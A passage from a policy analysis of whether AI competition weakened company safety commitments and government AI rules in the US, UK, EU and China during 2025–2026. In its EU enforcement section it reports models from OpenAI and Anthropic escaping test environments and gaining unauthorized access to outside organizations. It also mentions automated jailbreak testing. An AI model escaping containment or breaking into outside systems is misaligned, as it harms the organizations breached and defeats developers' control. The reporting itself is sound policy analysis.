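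METR's review suggests that these changes have some practical effect. METR thought the public report understated how much AI progress had accelerated, and it was able to publish that disagreement and disclose whether redactions affected its conclusions. But an outside reviewer can't stop a company from training a model, and competition limits what the public learns. According to Zinner, Anthropic said its redactions were meant to withhold information that could speed up other developers. This secrecy might protect the company's business, slow a dangerous race, or both.

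Testing methods improved as well. Anthropic built an automated system that looks for jailbreaks, which are ways of getting a model to ignore its safeguards. The company wanted the system to at least match everyone in its bug bounty program, which pays outsiders to find these weaknesses. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* says the company compared the system's results with bounties held from April to September 2026 and declared the goal met in October, about three months early. Anthropic judged its own success, and the test covered only safeguards against biological weapons. Still, if machines can find more weaknesses than hundreds of people can, a shorter test may sometimes be better.

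The frameworks haven't become weaker in every respect. Anthropic gave up a firm promise to stop but took on new disclosure duties, while OpenAI added both a clause about rivals and protections against misaligned models. This is roughly what one would expect from a race, because publishing a report burdens a company much less than holding back a model for months.

### What the AI Safety Index shows

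The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce extreme risks from technology, has expert reviewers compare AI companies about twice a year. Its *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* graded nine companies. According to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Anthropic Tops 2026 AI Safety Index*, the reviewers used public data and information from the companies to judge them on risk assessment, current harms, safety frameworks, existential safety, governance and accountability, and information sharing.

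Anthropic came first with 2.66, a C+. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind scored 2.01, which each earned a C. Meta rose from sixth place to fourth, and xAI fell from fourth to seventh. xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral received failing grades. OpenAI led in risk assessment because it ran a broader set of tests and worked with various outside testers, which partly conflicts with the account of OpenAI cutting its testing short.

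Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026) reports that the reviewers also said Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier commitments to pause. This is the best sign that more than two companies retreated from their commitments. Yet three of the four ranked at the top, so a company can weaken a central promise and still look more careful than its competitors.

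The grades are less useful for finding the cause. If race pressure were the main influence, the companies under the most pressure should have weakened their safeguards the most. xAI's fall might fit that pattern, since the model by Armstrong and colleagues gives a company that is behind a reason to take risks. But Meta was also trying to catch up, and it improved. Mistral finished last despite being based in the European Union, which has some of the strictest AI rules. Smaller companies may also score badly because they have fewer safety staff or publish less.

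eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* (2026) points out that the index's scores don't certify how safely a model works in practice. Companies earn part of their score for good policies and disclosure, so an overall score could stay the same even if a company replaced a promise to stop with one to publish information.

### Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon

Competition can undo much of a restriction's effect even when a company keeps the restriction. The Future of Life Institute's reviewers noted that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta all gradually reversed their earlier bans on military use between 2024 and 2026. Anthropic kept some limits, and in early 2026 it refused to let the Defense Department use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic surveillance, according to Axios' *Safety guardrails loosen as AI rivalries grows*.

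The department stopped using Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and labeled the company a supply-chain risk. Within hours, OpenAI agreed to supply its models for classified networks, according to Axios. OpenAI says it shares many of Anthropic's concerns, but critics think its terms still allow a wide range of military uses, including surveillance of Americans.

Courts have since ruled differently on two versions of the designation, which rest on different laws. In August 2026, a federal court in California ruled that one was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech. On September 25, a federal appeals court upheld the other by two votes to one. The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. In October, Anthropic asked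 the full appeals court to rehear the case, The Next Web reported. The September ruling still stood in mid-November.

Anthropic's refusal had limited effect because the Pentagon could get a powerful model from a competitor. The refusal could keep AI out of the uses Anthropic objected to only if its competitors held to similar limits. If all the leading companies had refused, the department would have had to accept their terms or do without their models.

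The designation itself looks more like government pressure than competition. A customer who prefers a competitor's terms can switch, but the government also imposed a penalty. Having another supplier available probably made the penalty easier to impose, though OpenAI's announcement came too late to have caused it. The appeals court's reasoning could also discourage other companies, even those with no close rivals, from keeping control over how the government uses their models.

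The government tried to make Anthropic drop a restriction, and Anthropic went to court. This targeted a company's safeguards more directly than repealing a law would. A race with China may have made officials less patient, but they might have wanted full control over military technology even without the race.

Anthropic revised its safety framework in the same period, but nothing in its stated reasons suggests that the revision was a concession to the Pentagon. The framework covers catastrophic risks, while separate usage rules address other concerns.

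Anthropic's refusal also seems to have won it customers. Claude rose to the top of Apple's App Store download chart in the days after the dispute, which suggests that competition can reward restraint. But the jump in downloads is weak evidence that customers will reward safety work they can't easily see, such as an extra month of testing, because the refusal was in the news and some of the new users may have been making a political point.

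### How much of the weakening came from competition

The main changes differ a lot in how well the evidence connects them to rivals.

| Change | Best evidence of competition | Other likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's conditions for delay (2026) | Written clause and stated motive | Thresholds were hard to measure |
| OpenAI's clause about rivals (2025) | Written clause | A rival's release changes the risk that OpenAI's safeguards can prevent |
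| Shorter testing at OpenAI (2025) | Reported motive | Automated tests were faster |
| Late model cards at Google and xAI (2025) | Timing | Documentation was a low priority |
| OpenAI dropping persuasion (2025) | Timing | Narrower definition of severe harm |
| Anthropic excluding more insiders from a security standard (2025) | Timing | Lower estimate of the risk, or cost |

In the last case, Anthropic decided that its security standard didn't need to protect against sophisticated insiders, such as employees who might steal a model. It argued that theft by the few employees capable of it would add little to the dangers the standard addressed. That judgment may have been sound, but it was also convenient, because protecting a company from its own staff is expensive and slows their work.

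The cost of safety measures is difficult to separate from competition. The test is what a company does when its rivals bear the same cost, as they would under a rule that binds every competitor. Anthropic has promised to delay in that situation, but the promise has not had a real test. If Anthropic delayed only when its rivals did, competition would look like the main cause of weaker commitments, but if it found reasons to go ahead anyway, cost would be a better explanation.

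On current evidence, competition probably explains most of the weakening in companies' promises to delay or stop, and some of the reduction in testing time. There is too little evidence to attribute much of the other changes to competition. This is narrower than a general collapse of company safety work, but the promises to delay or stop mattered more than most other commitments because they were meant to apply when a company had the most to lose by keeping them.

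As a remedy, Anthropic proposes that outside bodies decide which developers must prove that their systems are safe and whether the proof is good enough. National regulation is one way to do this. Max Tegmark, the Future of Life Institute's president, told Axios that AI companies had spent years stalling such regulation and were to blame for the race. If he is right, the companies helped create the pressure they now cite as a reason for weaker promises. Either way, Anthropic has made its strictest safeguards depend on what its competitors do, and only a government could bind all those competitors.

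## Did the race cause the United States to withdraw federal AI rules in 2025?

The dates and official texts suggest that the AI race had little to do with President Trump's revocation of Executive Order 14110, and more to do with what his administration did afterward. The order, which President Biden issued in October 2023, was a modest start on binding all the leading American developers. It required companies building the most powerful models to report on them, whatever their competitors did. Trump revoked it on January 20, 2025, his first day back in office, and six months later his administration published an AI Action Plan titled "Winning the Race".

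### What the 2023 order required

Most of the order told federal agencies to study AI, write guidance or manage their own use of it. The main demands on AI companies are in section 4.2 of the text, which appeared in the Federal Register as *Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2023). They applied to "dual-use foundation models", meaning broadly capable models that could pose a serious security risk, for instance by helping non-experts make biological weapons or by evading human control. Until the Commerce Department set its own criteria, that meant any model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences such as DNA. Developers had to tell the government about:

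- current and planned training, and how they protected it from attackers
- who held the model's weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and how they secured them
- the results of red-team tests, in which testers look for dangerous behavior, and what the company did in response

Owners of very large computing clusters also had to report the clusters' location and computing power. A cluster just over the reporting threshold, running at its theoretical maximum speed, could perform 10²⁶ operations in about 12 days.

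Section 4.2 gave the government no power to stop a release. Until official testing guidance existed, it also didn't require any particular test. A company had to hand over the results of whatever red-teaming it had done on biological weapons, software vulnerabilities and a few other dangers. A company that tested less would have had less to report, so this federal safeguard depended heavily on the companies' own safeguards.

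The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), part of the Commerce Department, was to issue the guidance, and companies were free to ignore it. NIST's new AI Safety Institute helped with the guidance. Commerce set up the institute under older powers and announced it the day after the order, though many people think the order created it, according to Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Trump's Week One Actions on AI*. Covington's *The White House Sets Forth Vision for AI Procurement and Deployment* (2025) lists other voluntary parts of Biden's approach, including NIST's AI Risk Management Framework and promises by more than a dozen companies to test their models and share safety information.

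Commerce sent companies a mandatory survey in January 2024 and in September proposed making the reports quarterly. It estimated in the proposal (Federal Register, 2024) that zero to 15 companies exceeded the thresholds and that the paperwork would take them 5,000 hours a year in total, about the work of two and a half full-time employees. Even if the true figure were ten times higher, it is hard to see how the order "hamstrung" American AI companies, as David Sacks claimed.

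Opponents had better reason to worry about what the order might lead to. It also directed officials to work toward making some safety guidelines mandatory for critical infrastructure, and a government that knows about every large training run could more easily start licensing them.

### What ended and what survived

Trump revoked the order and 77 other actions in *Initial Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). The requirement to submit safety test results ended that day, and work on the proposed rules stopped, according to IAPP's *Trump rescinds Biden's AI safety executive order*.

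Much of the rest survived because agencies had finished it or it had never depended on the order. Axios' *What's next for the AI executive order* (2024) reported that agencies had met more than 100 of the order's deadlines by December 2024. One policy expert told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025), "The executive order's work is completed, whether or not it's rescinded." According to AI Governance Handbook's *US Federal*, NIST's voluntary framework stayed in place and anti-discrimination law still applied to AI, although two agencies withdrew their guidance on the subject. The AI Safety Institute also stayed open.

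The withdrawal therefore weakened oversight of catastrophic risks mainly by ending the compulsory reports. Officials could still ask a company for its test results, but the company could now refuse more easily.

### A new policy of AI dominance

Three days later, Trump signed Executive Order 14179, *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). It made "global AI dominance" the goal of American policy and required Trump's advisers on science, AI and national security to write an action plan within 180 days. They also had to review everything agencies had done under Biden's order and identify anything that stood in the way of the new goal. Fortune (2025) noted that the order didn't name any existing policy that was holding AI back.

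In June 2025, the AI Safety Institute became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. Its mission shifted toward standards, national security and competitiveness, according to the AI Governance Handbook. The Action Plan then gave it a role in assessing the security implications of foreign frontier AI, according to Akin Gump's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*. The change was smaller than it may seem, because the institute had never been able to block a model, and national security work covers some of the same dangers, such as biological weapons and cyberattacks. But an agency whose mission includes competitiveness may be slower to publish bad news about an American company.

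The Action Plan, published in July, called for cutting red tape, building data centers faster and discouraging state AI laws, but it also supported research on interpretability, the study of how models work internally. Arbel and Tokson point out that the plan recommended removing references to misinformation, diversity and climate change from federal safety frameworks. Race pressure is a poor explanation for that recommendation, because removing climate change from a voluntary document wouldn't help a company develop models any faster.

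### The promise came before DeepSeek's R1

DeepSeek released R1, its rival to OpenAI's o1, on the day Trump revoked Biden's AI order. Transformer reported that Sacks soon cited R1 as proof that the race was "very competitive" and that Trump had been right to revoke the order. But R1 can't have caused the revocation, because Trump had been promising it for more than a year.

He began signaling that he would cancel the order soon after Biden signed it, according to Fortune (2024). The Washington Times (2024) quotes him telling a rally in Iowa that December that he would do so "on Day One" and ban the use of AI to censor Americans. The Republican Party put the repeal in its platform in July 2024. The official reasons changed over time:

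| Date | Text | Main complaint or aim | Mention of a rival or race |
|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | Trump's pledge in Iowa | AI censorship | None |
| July 2024 | Republican platform | Obstacles to innovation and "Radical Leftwing ideas" | None in the AI passage |
| January 20, 2025 | Revocation of 78 actions | Diversity, border and climate policy | None |
| January 23, 2025 | Executive Order 14179 | Barriers to innovation and ideological bias | "Global AI dominance", with no country named |
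| July 2025 | AI Action Plan | Red tape and slow construction | "A race to achieve global dominance" |

The language of rivalry became stronger after the decision to repeal the AI order. The platform promised to end China's favorable trade status and stop it from buying American real estate, but didn't give China as a reason for repealing the order.

In a fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Takes Action to Enhance America's AI Leadership* (2025), the White House later attributed the revocation to the January 23 order instead, and said that Biden's requirements would "threaten American technological leadership". Trump again linked the revocation to that order in *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence* (2025), his December order on state laws. This could be careless drafting, but it attributes the decision to a document about leading the world in AI rather than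 one about diversity, borders and climate.

Official texts don't show every motive, and some critics warned before the election that Biden's order could lose the United States its lead over China, as the Washington Examiner reported. Still, Trump promised in 2023 to repeal the order, before the American lead on Chatbot Arena shrank. If he had been responding to China catching up, he would more likely have made the promise a year later.

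### A change of party

The election best explains the timing. *Trump Rescinds Biden AI Executive Order* (Frazier, 2025), written the next day, described the revocation as a kept campaign promise. Trump also revoked Biden's orders on clean cars and climate-related financial risk in the same order, and his platform promised to cut regulation across the economy, which suggests a general dislike of regulation.

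If Kamala Harris had won the 2024 election, she would have faced the same Chinese competitors and DeepSeek's R1. But she would probably have kept Biden's order, because she had presented it to a global AI summit in 2023 as a model of the American approach.

The change of party doesn't explain why Republicans opposed the order. In his first term, Trump signed orders on AI research and on "trustworthy" AI in government, and the expert who spoke to The Philadelphia Inquirer said Biden had built on those themes. A software industry lobbyist told Fortune in 2024 that there was "a lot of similarity" between the two administrations' approaches. Republican hostility was therefore fairly new, and the early emphasis on censorship suggests that fear of politically biased AI helped to produce it.

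Trump also kept part of Biden's AI policy at first. The Conference Board's *Rescinding AI Safety Executive Order* notes that he left in place an order meant to speed up the construction of data centers. Biden had signed it only six days earlier, but Trump probably didn't overlook it, because his list of revocations included an order signed two days after it. He revoked the data center order in July, according to CounselStack. Either race pressure or company influence would explain why he initially kept the order that helped companies build while dropping the one that made them report.

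### Company influence

Investors had asked for the repeal. In July 2024, Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz explained on a podcast why they supported Trump. Andreessen said the United States was about to "deliberately hamstring ourselves" while China moved ahead, and he objected in particular to the order's computing threshold. Fortune reported that Horowitz read out the platform's promise to repeal the order, called it a good plan and said the two had discussed the proposals with Trump at a dinner.

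Trump had made his pledge in Iowa seven months before that podcast, and the companies gave to his inauguration fund after it. The day after the revocation, Alexandr Wang, chief executive of the data company Scale AI, told Trump in a full-page newspaper ad that "America Must Win the AI War". Investors probably reinforced a promise Trump had already made, unless they had persuaded him privately in 2023.

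The companies that had to file reports don't seem to have led the campaign either. Several had volunteered to share safety information, and Americans for Responsible Innovation said the AI Safety Institute was very popular with a wide range of AI interests.

Industry had a clearer path to influencing the Action Plan. Executive Order 14179 put three advisers in charge of the plan, and two of them, Sacks and Michael Kratsios, came from the technology industry. Kratsios, the science adviser, had been a managing director at Scale AI. The plan included faster data center construction and more government use of AI, both of which OpenAI had requested. But a president who already wants light regulation tends to hire people who agree with him, so the advisers' backgrounds don't prove that companies changed the policy.

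### Objections to the order's legal basis

Congress has never given a federal agency broad power to regulate AI, as the Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025) explains. Biden therefore relied on the Defense Production Act, a Korean War-era law that lets presidents prepare American industry to support national defense. The Commerce Department argued that the law let it demand information to study whether industry could provide that support. It reasoned that weapons makers would soon build AI models into their products, so the government needed to know whether the models were reliable and secure.

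Critics thought this stretched the law too far. In the R Street Institute's *GOP platform distinguishes party from Democrats on tech matters*, Adam Thierer says the White House "should not have tried to make AI laws by executive decree".

That is a serious objection, but it doesn't fit what Trump did. An administration concerned mainly about the Defense Production Act could have withdrawn only section 4.2, or asked Congress to pass a reporting law. Trump revoked the whole order, including guidance that raised no such problem, and the texts in the table contain no complaints about the order's legal authority.

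The rules were easy to repeal because they rested on an executive order, which Trump could revoke with only his signature. If a law had required the reports, a change of president would have been much less likely to end them, because repealing the law would have taken a majority in both houses of Congress and probably 60 votes in the Senate.

### Rivalry with China under two presidents

Biden's officials worried about China at least as much as Trump's did. Axios reporters wrote in January 2025 that every background conversation with Biden's top team came back to China, according to Transformer. Yet the same administration issued the 2023 order and restricted chip exports, so race pressure doesn't necessarily lead to weaker rules.

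Commerce even used international competition to justify the reports. It argued that the American defense industry had to adopt advanced AI to stay competitive, and that officials needed the information partly to decide whether to stimulate development. So a government that believes it is in a race may well want more information about its own companies.

Race pressure may still have limited what Biden was willing to require. His order required reports, which are a light burden, and stopped well short of licensing. But Biden couldn't have created a full licensing system without Congress, so the order's limited requirements are weak evidence of race pressure.

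Export policy also changed between the two presidents, while the rival stayed the same. In its last days, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which limited chip exports worldwide. According to the law firm Miller & Chevalier, officials would have presumptively denied licenses for China, and the rule also aimed to stop Chinese companies from using data centers abroad. Companies had until May 15, 2025, to comply fully. Two days earlier, Commerce announced it wouldn't enforce the rule, according to GAO's *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026).

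The Trump administration loosened both a rule meant to slow China and one that applied to American developers. Sacks thought the United States would win if the world ran on American technology, so he saw selling chips abroad as part of the race, while Biden's team thought it would win by keeping the best chips from China. Both believed they were in a race, but that belief didn't determine which rules they chose.

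### A justification that helped the decision last

The race was probably a justification for the revocation rather than its cause. Trump had decided to revoke the rules by the end of 2023, for reasons that had more to do with speech, partisanship and a general dislike of regulation than with the race. The official argument about global leadership came later. Fear of China may have increased support for repeal among investors and some Republicans, but it doesn't seem to have been necessary.

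The race more plausibly helped cause the Action Plan, which is organized around winning it. But some of the plan's proposals were made for other reasons, and building data centers faster didn't require weaker safety rules.

The race also probably helped the decision last. After R1, anyone who wanted to restore the reports had to explain why the United States should burden its companies just as China was catching up. Democrats felt this pressure too. Arbel and Tokson quote Senate Democratic leader Chuck Schumer warning that if America fell behind China on AI, "we will fall behind everywhere". But the effect had limits. In June 2026, with the race still going on, Trump signed an order that includes some tasks similar to those in Biden's, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence*.

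A delay in restoring a safeguard can matter as much as its failure. Suppose a new government removes a federal rule each time it has been in force for eight years. If restoring it takes one year, the rule is missing 11% of the time (one year in nine). If the race narrative lengthens the delay to four years, the rule is missing a third of the time (four years in twelve). The public would then rely on company safeguards alone for longer, even though the race hadn't removed the rule.

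In April 2025, OpenAI added its clause about rivals and moved to faster testing. Its competitors no longer had a federal duty to report their test results. The revocation of that duty may have contributed to OpenAI's changes, but there is little sign that it did, since OpenAI didn't give it as a reason. OpenAI's safeguards and the federal rules seem to have weakened within three months of each other for largely different reasons, and the race then made the federal rules harder to restore.

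## Did other governments retreat for the same reason?

A change of party in Washington can't explain what other governments did. If race pressure is a shared cause, AI rules should have loosened in several countries at about the same time, whoever governed them, and most of all where frontier AI companies are or might be based. Britain fits this fairly well, since it put off a law it had promised. The European Union postponed a large part of its AI Act but kept the part covering the most powerful models and began to enforce it. China, which is also in the race, added binding rules.

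### From Bletchley to New Delhi

Governments have held four large summits on AI since 2023. The texts they signed are not binding, so they are better evidence of what governments wanted to discuss than of how well governments protected people.

| Summit | Official name | Who signed the main text | Catastrophic risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | AI Safety Summit | 28 countries and the EU, including the US and China | A warning of "serious, even catastrophic, harm" |
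| Seoul, May 2024 | AI Seoul Summit | 27 countries and the EU (ministers' statement), without China | A plan to define thresholds for severe risks |
| Paris, February 2025 | AI Action Summit | About 60 countries and blocs, including China but not the US or UK | No warning of catastrophe |
| New Delhi, February 2026 | AI Impact Summit | More than 80 countries, including the US, UK and China | Little beyond a general call for secure AI |

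At Seoul, 16 companies also promised to publish safety frameworks before the next summit, and not to develop or deploy any model whose risks they couldn't keep below the thresholds they had set. Paris was the obvious occasion for governments to check on them. Instead, the signatories of the Paris statement briefly noted the companies' promises. They listed "safe" and "secure" among many aims for AI, including open, inclusive, transparent and ethical, according to HCAMag's *Over 60 signatories push for 'inclusive, open' approach to AI*.

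France chose the name "AI Action Summit" in 2024, before Trump won the election, so the timing doesn't support blaming his administration for the change of subject. Associated Press' *JD Vance rails against 'excessive regulation' of AI at Paris summit* (2025) reported that the French organizers hoped to attract investment and make Europe a credible contender in an industry shaped by competition between the United States and China.

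France had also tried to weaken the AI Act earlier. In November 2023, the month of the Bletchley summit, it joined Germany and Italy in proposing that codes of conduct replace binding duties for general-purpose models, which other AI products build on. France had Mistral and Germany had Aleph Alpha, both young companies hoping to compete with American developers. The three governments lost most of that argument. Their proposal is a good example of what the shared-cause view predicts, because France and Germany wanted lighter rules for the kind of model in which they had a stake. It is equally good evidence of lobbying, since both companies had pressed for the change.

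### Vance's speech and two refusals to sign

Vice President Vance's speech in Paris made the change much more explicit. *JD Vance preaches innovation above all* (Nover, 2025) reported that he said he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" rather than AI safety. According to the transcript in The Spectator's *Read*, he said that "the AI future is not going to be won by hand-wringing about safety". He criticized the EU's Digital Services Act, a law on online platforms, and warned about hostile states that use AI for surveillance and censorship. He also said that not all safety concerns "go out the window", a qualification that The Daily Signal (2025) included but many summaries left out.

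The US Chamber of Commerce's Richards (2025) welcomed the speech as a "much-needed paradigm shift" after two summits on safety. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute said it showed the American government "wanted no part" of the earlier summits' pessimistic recommendations, according to Nextgov's *Vance calls for more open AI policy at Paris summit* (2025).

ThePrint counted 58 countries, the EU and the African Union among the signatories of the Paris statement, and named the United States and Britain as the two big absentees. The two governments gave nearly opposite public reasons. Vance objected to excessive regulation and to the safety agenda behind it. Britain's stated reasons suggest it found the text too weak. The British government said the statement lacked practical clarity on global governance and didn't deal properly with the harder questions about national security.

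There is some reason to doubt that account, since a Labour MP told The Guardian at the time that Britain had little choice but to follow the United States. But Britain did sign separate Paris agreements on cybersecurity and sustainability, so it wasn't copying the American position on every issue.

The largest announcements in Paris were about investment. President Macron presented €109 billion of mostly private investment in French AI and compared it to Stargate, the American data center project. European Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced a plan to mobilize €200 billion, including €20 billion for very large computing centers. Europe had clearly joined the AI race, but a government can subsidize data centers and still regulate the models that run in them, and the EU later did both.

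A year later in New Delhi, the head of the American delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that the United States totally rejected global governance of AI. The United States could still sign the summit's declaration, and did, because it was voluntary and committed its signatories to very little. That probably also explains why more countries signed it than had signed at Bletchley.

### Britain's missing bill

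Britain's Labour Party won the 2024 election after promising binding regulation for the handful of companies developing the most powerful models. Ministers had intended to publish a bill by the end of that year. In February 2025, The Guardian reported, citing Labour sources, that ministers had delayed it to stay close to the Trump administration and because they feared that rules would make the country less attractive to AI companies. In June, the technology secretary, Peter Kyle, said he wanted a broader bill that would also cover copyright, which meant at least another year's delay. The government still hadn't published one at the end of 2025.

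Three days after the Paris summit, Kyle renamed Britain's AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute. He said it would focus on dangers such as chemical and biological weapons, cyberattacks and serious crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. This was hardly a retreat on catastrophic risks. The institute went on testing frontier models, and in July 2025 it launched a £15 million fund for alignment research. But it depended on companies' cooperation for access to their models before release, and the missing bill was the most likely way to change that.

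Of the governments considered here, Britain's comes closest to a case of regulatory competition. If the reports are right, ministers worried about losing American investment and goodwill. There is little sign that they feared China would reach AGI while Britain was drafting a bill. The copyright dispute, in which musicians and authors fought the government's plans to let AI companies train on their work, would also have slowed almost any AI bill in 2025.

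### What the European Union postponed

The EU had more to withdraw because it already had a law, the AI Act. One part of the Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants, scores borrowers or helps the police, and AI used as a safety component in products like lifts and medical devices. Another covers general-purpose models, including those that frontier AI companies build.

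In November 2025 the Commission proposed the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments to the EU's digital laws. The part about AI became the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which moved several dates:

| Duty or ban | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Stand-alone high-risk systems | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2027 |
| High-risk AI inside regulated products | August 2, 2027 | August 2, 2028 |
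| Machine-readable marks on AI output, for systems already on the market | August 2, 2026 | December 2, 2026 |
| Ban on AI that makes sexual deepfakes or child abuse material | None | December 2, 2026 |
| General-purpose models | August 2, 2025 (enforcement from August 2, 2026) | Unchanged |

MoFo's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* explains that the Commission first wanted the high-risk duties to begin six or 12 months after standards and other guidance became available, and no later than the dates in the table. Parliament and the member states made those dates the fixed start, which gave companies certainty but denied the public any chance of an earlier one.

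Parliament approved the law in June 2026 by 423 votes to 57, with 174 abstentions, according to Agence Europe's *European Parliament gives final green light to simplification of EU rules*. It took effect on July 27, six days before the first high-risk duties would have applied.

Some of the changes were permanent. Companies now only have to take measures that support their staff's knowledge of AI, rather than ensure that staff know enough. The Act no longer applies directly to machinery, though the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. Other changes strengthened the law. The ban on sexual deepfakes followed a scandal over images made with xAI's Grok. The AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, gained wider powers over products that a company builds on its own models.

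### Why Brussels delayed the high-risk rules

Lawmakers' official reason, given in the regulation's preamble, was that the technical standards companies would use to comply were late, as were the national authorities that would supervise them. They argued that keeping the original date would have raised costs too much to be justified.

There is good independent evidence for the delays. The committee that drafts the standards had signaled that the full set might not be ready before December 2026, four months after the duties were supposed to begin. The Commission missed two deadlines for guidance on which systems count as high-risk, according to Digital Watch's *Commission delays high risk AI guidance*. Member states were also late. By March 2026, only eight of the 27 had told the Commission about the contact points they should have set up by August 2025, according to a European Parliament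 briefing cited in 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*.

Lawmakers' choice of which duties to relax also supports the official reason. They relaxed the high-risk rules, which depend on standards that didn't exist, but left alone the rules for general-purpose models, which rely on a code of practice that experts had finished in July 2025. A government afraid of losing the race to build the best model would more likely have loosened the rules on models before those on high-risk uses such as recruitment software.

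Late standards don't explain every change. Lawmakers could have kept the old duty on staff training, and kept machinery under the Act, without the missing standards. Competitiveness, the other reason officials gave, is a more convincing explanation for those changes. In EEAS's *Artificial Intelligence*, a press release from the member states' Council, the Cypriot minister Marilena Raouna called the law a "decisive step towards a more competitive European Union". The European Commission (2025) wanted to cut companies' administrative burdens by at least 25% by the end of 2029, and by 35% for small and medium-sized ones.

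The Council traced this campaign to October 2024, when EU leaders responded to reports by Mario Draghi and Enrico Letta on Europe's weak economy. By mid-2026 the Commission had proposed ten simplification packages, covering areas such as agriculture, chemicals, cars and food safety. The coincidence explanation predicts this broad pattern, whereas an AI race can't explain why the EU simplified its rules on animal feed. The campaign and the race are still partly connected, because Draghi measured Europe's weakness against the United States and China and wanted it to catch up in advanced technology. But his concern was lost growth and productivity, and he did not argue that Europe had to reach AGI first.

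American pressure is harder to assess, because both sides had reasons to misdescribe it. In August 2025, Trump threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules hurt American companies. Euronews (2025) reported that in September a Commission official still said the coming package would not completely overhaul the AI Act. By early November the Commission was considering a delay, which Anadolu Agency's *EU considers delay to landmark AI Act amid US, industry pressure* (2025) linked to lobbying by large technology companies and the Trump administration. A Commission spokesman, Thomas Regnier, said the concerns came from industry and member states. Asked about American pressure, he replied that the EU listens to concerns but that a country outside the EU doesn't decide its laws, according to Bloomberg Government's *EU Commission Could Address AI Act Concerns in Nov. 19 Package* (2025).

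The order of events is compatible with American influence, but between those events, in October, EU leaders asked for further simplification, "including on digital", according to the European Commission's presentation *Digital Omnibus* (2025). American influence also doesn't easily explain the final law, which kept the duties on general-purpose models. Most of the leading developers of these models are American, so relaxing the duties would have been the most valuable concession to Washington. American pressure may have affected the timing or made European officials readier to listen to companies, but it didn't secure the concession American frontier companies would have wanted most.

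### Enforcement against OpenAI and Anthropic

The AI Office gained its enforcement powers over general-purpose models on August 2, 2026, as planned. It can demand documents, test models, order companies to reduce risks, restrict a model's sale and impose fines. The maximum fine is 3% of a company's worldwide annual sales or €15 million (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*). A company that expects to gain more than that from a few months' lead might treat a fine as a business expense, but it would find losing the European market harder to accept.

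The office got its first real cases from two incidents that summer. OpenAI disclosed in July that its models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform that hosts AI models. Anthropic said its Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorized access to three outside organizations. Brando Benifei, who led Parliament's work on the AI Act, complained that the EU had learned about the OpenAI case from a company blog post.

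The office sent its first formal requests for information on August 24, three weeks after its powers began, according to *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Mätzler, who wrote the article and is a lawyer whose firm represents AI companies in the EU, describes the office's earlier approach as very cooperative. The tone changed in September, when Regnier said it was "high time for these providers to get their house in order" and added that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

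OpenAI and Anthropic had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (Constantin, 2026). The Commission asked how many incidents had occurred, how they affected the EU and what the companies had changed in response. It was still assessing the replies in early December. Formal investigations could open that month or in January, according to a Bloomberg report cited in *EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026).

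The cases could still fail. The AI Act exempts research, and both incidents happened during testing, so some lawyers doubt that the Act covers them. Officials may argue that the companies failed to assess the risks of their internal work. If the lawyers are right, the Act left out some of the most dangerous moments in a model's development even before any omnibus.

The AI Office is also small. *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026) reports that its evaluation unit had 36 staff in July. In November, three civil society groups, two members of the European Parliament and several researchers told EU leaders in a letter that the most demanding duties depend on what companies declare about themselves. They asked for the capacity to verify claims about computing power and test results. Uuk (2026) summarized the letter in *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* for the Future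 of Life Institute, which itself favors stricter rules. Biden's reporting requirement also relied on companies' own declarations, a weakness that any race would make worse.

Even so, within about four months the EU went from duties nobody could enforce to formal questions, public threats and possible investigations, while American and Chinese companies were competing as hard as ever.

### China's rules tightened, but not on frontier development

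China is the best comparison because it is in the same rivalry but differs in almost every other way. It had no change of government, it doesn't answer to American diplomats, and its companies can't lobby in public as American ones do.

Chinese regulators gave way early, softening their main rules for generative AI before finalizing them in July 2023. The April draft required providers to guarantee that training data was true and accurate. The final version required only effective measures to improve the data's quality, and it exempted AI that companies develop without offering it to the public in China. At the time, Chinese models were well behind ChatGPT, and China's economy was weak.

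The direction since 2025 has mostly been toward more rules:

- Since September 2025, companies have had to label AI-generated text, images, audio and video.
- An amended Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, calls for both faster AI development and better monitoring of its risks.
- In December 2025, the internet regulator proposed rules for chatbots that imitate human personalities, including duties to step in when users become dependent or talk of suicide.

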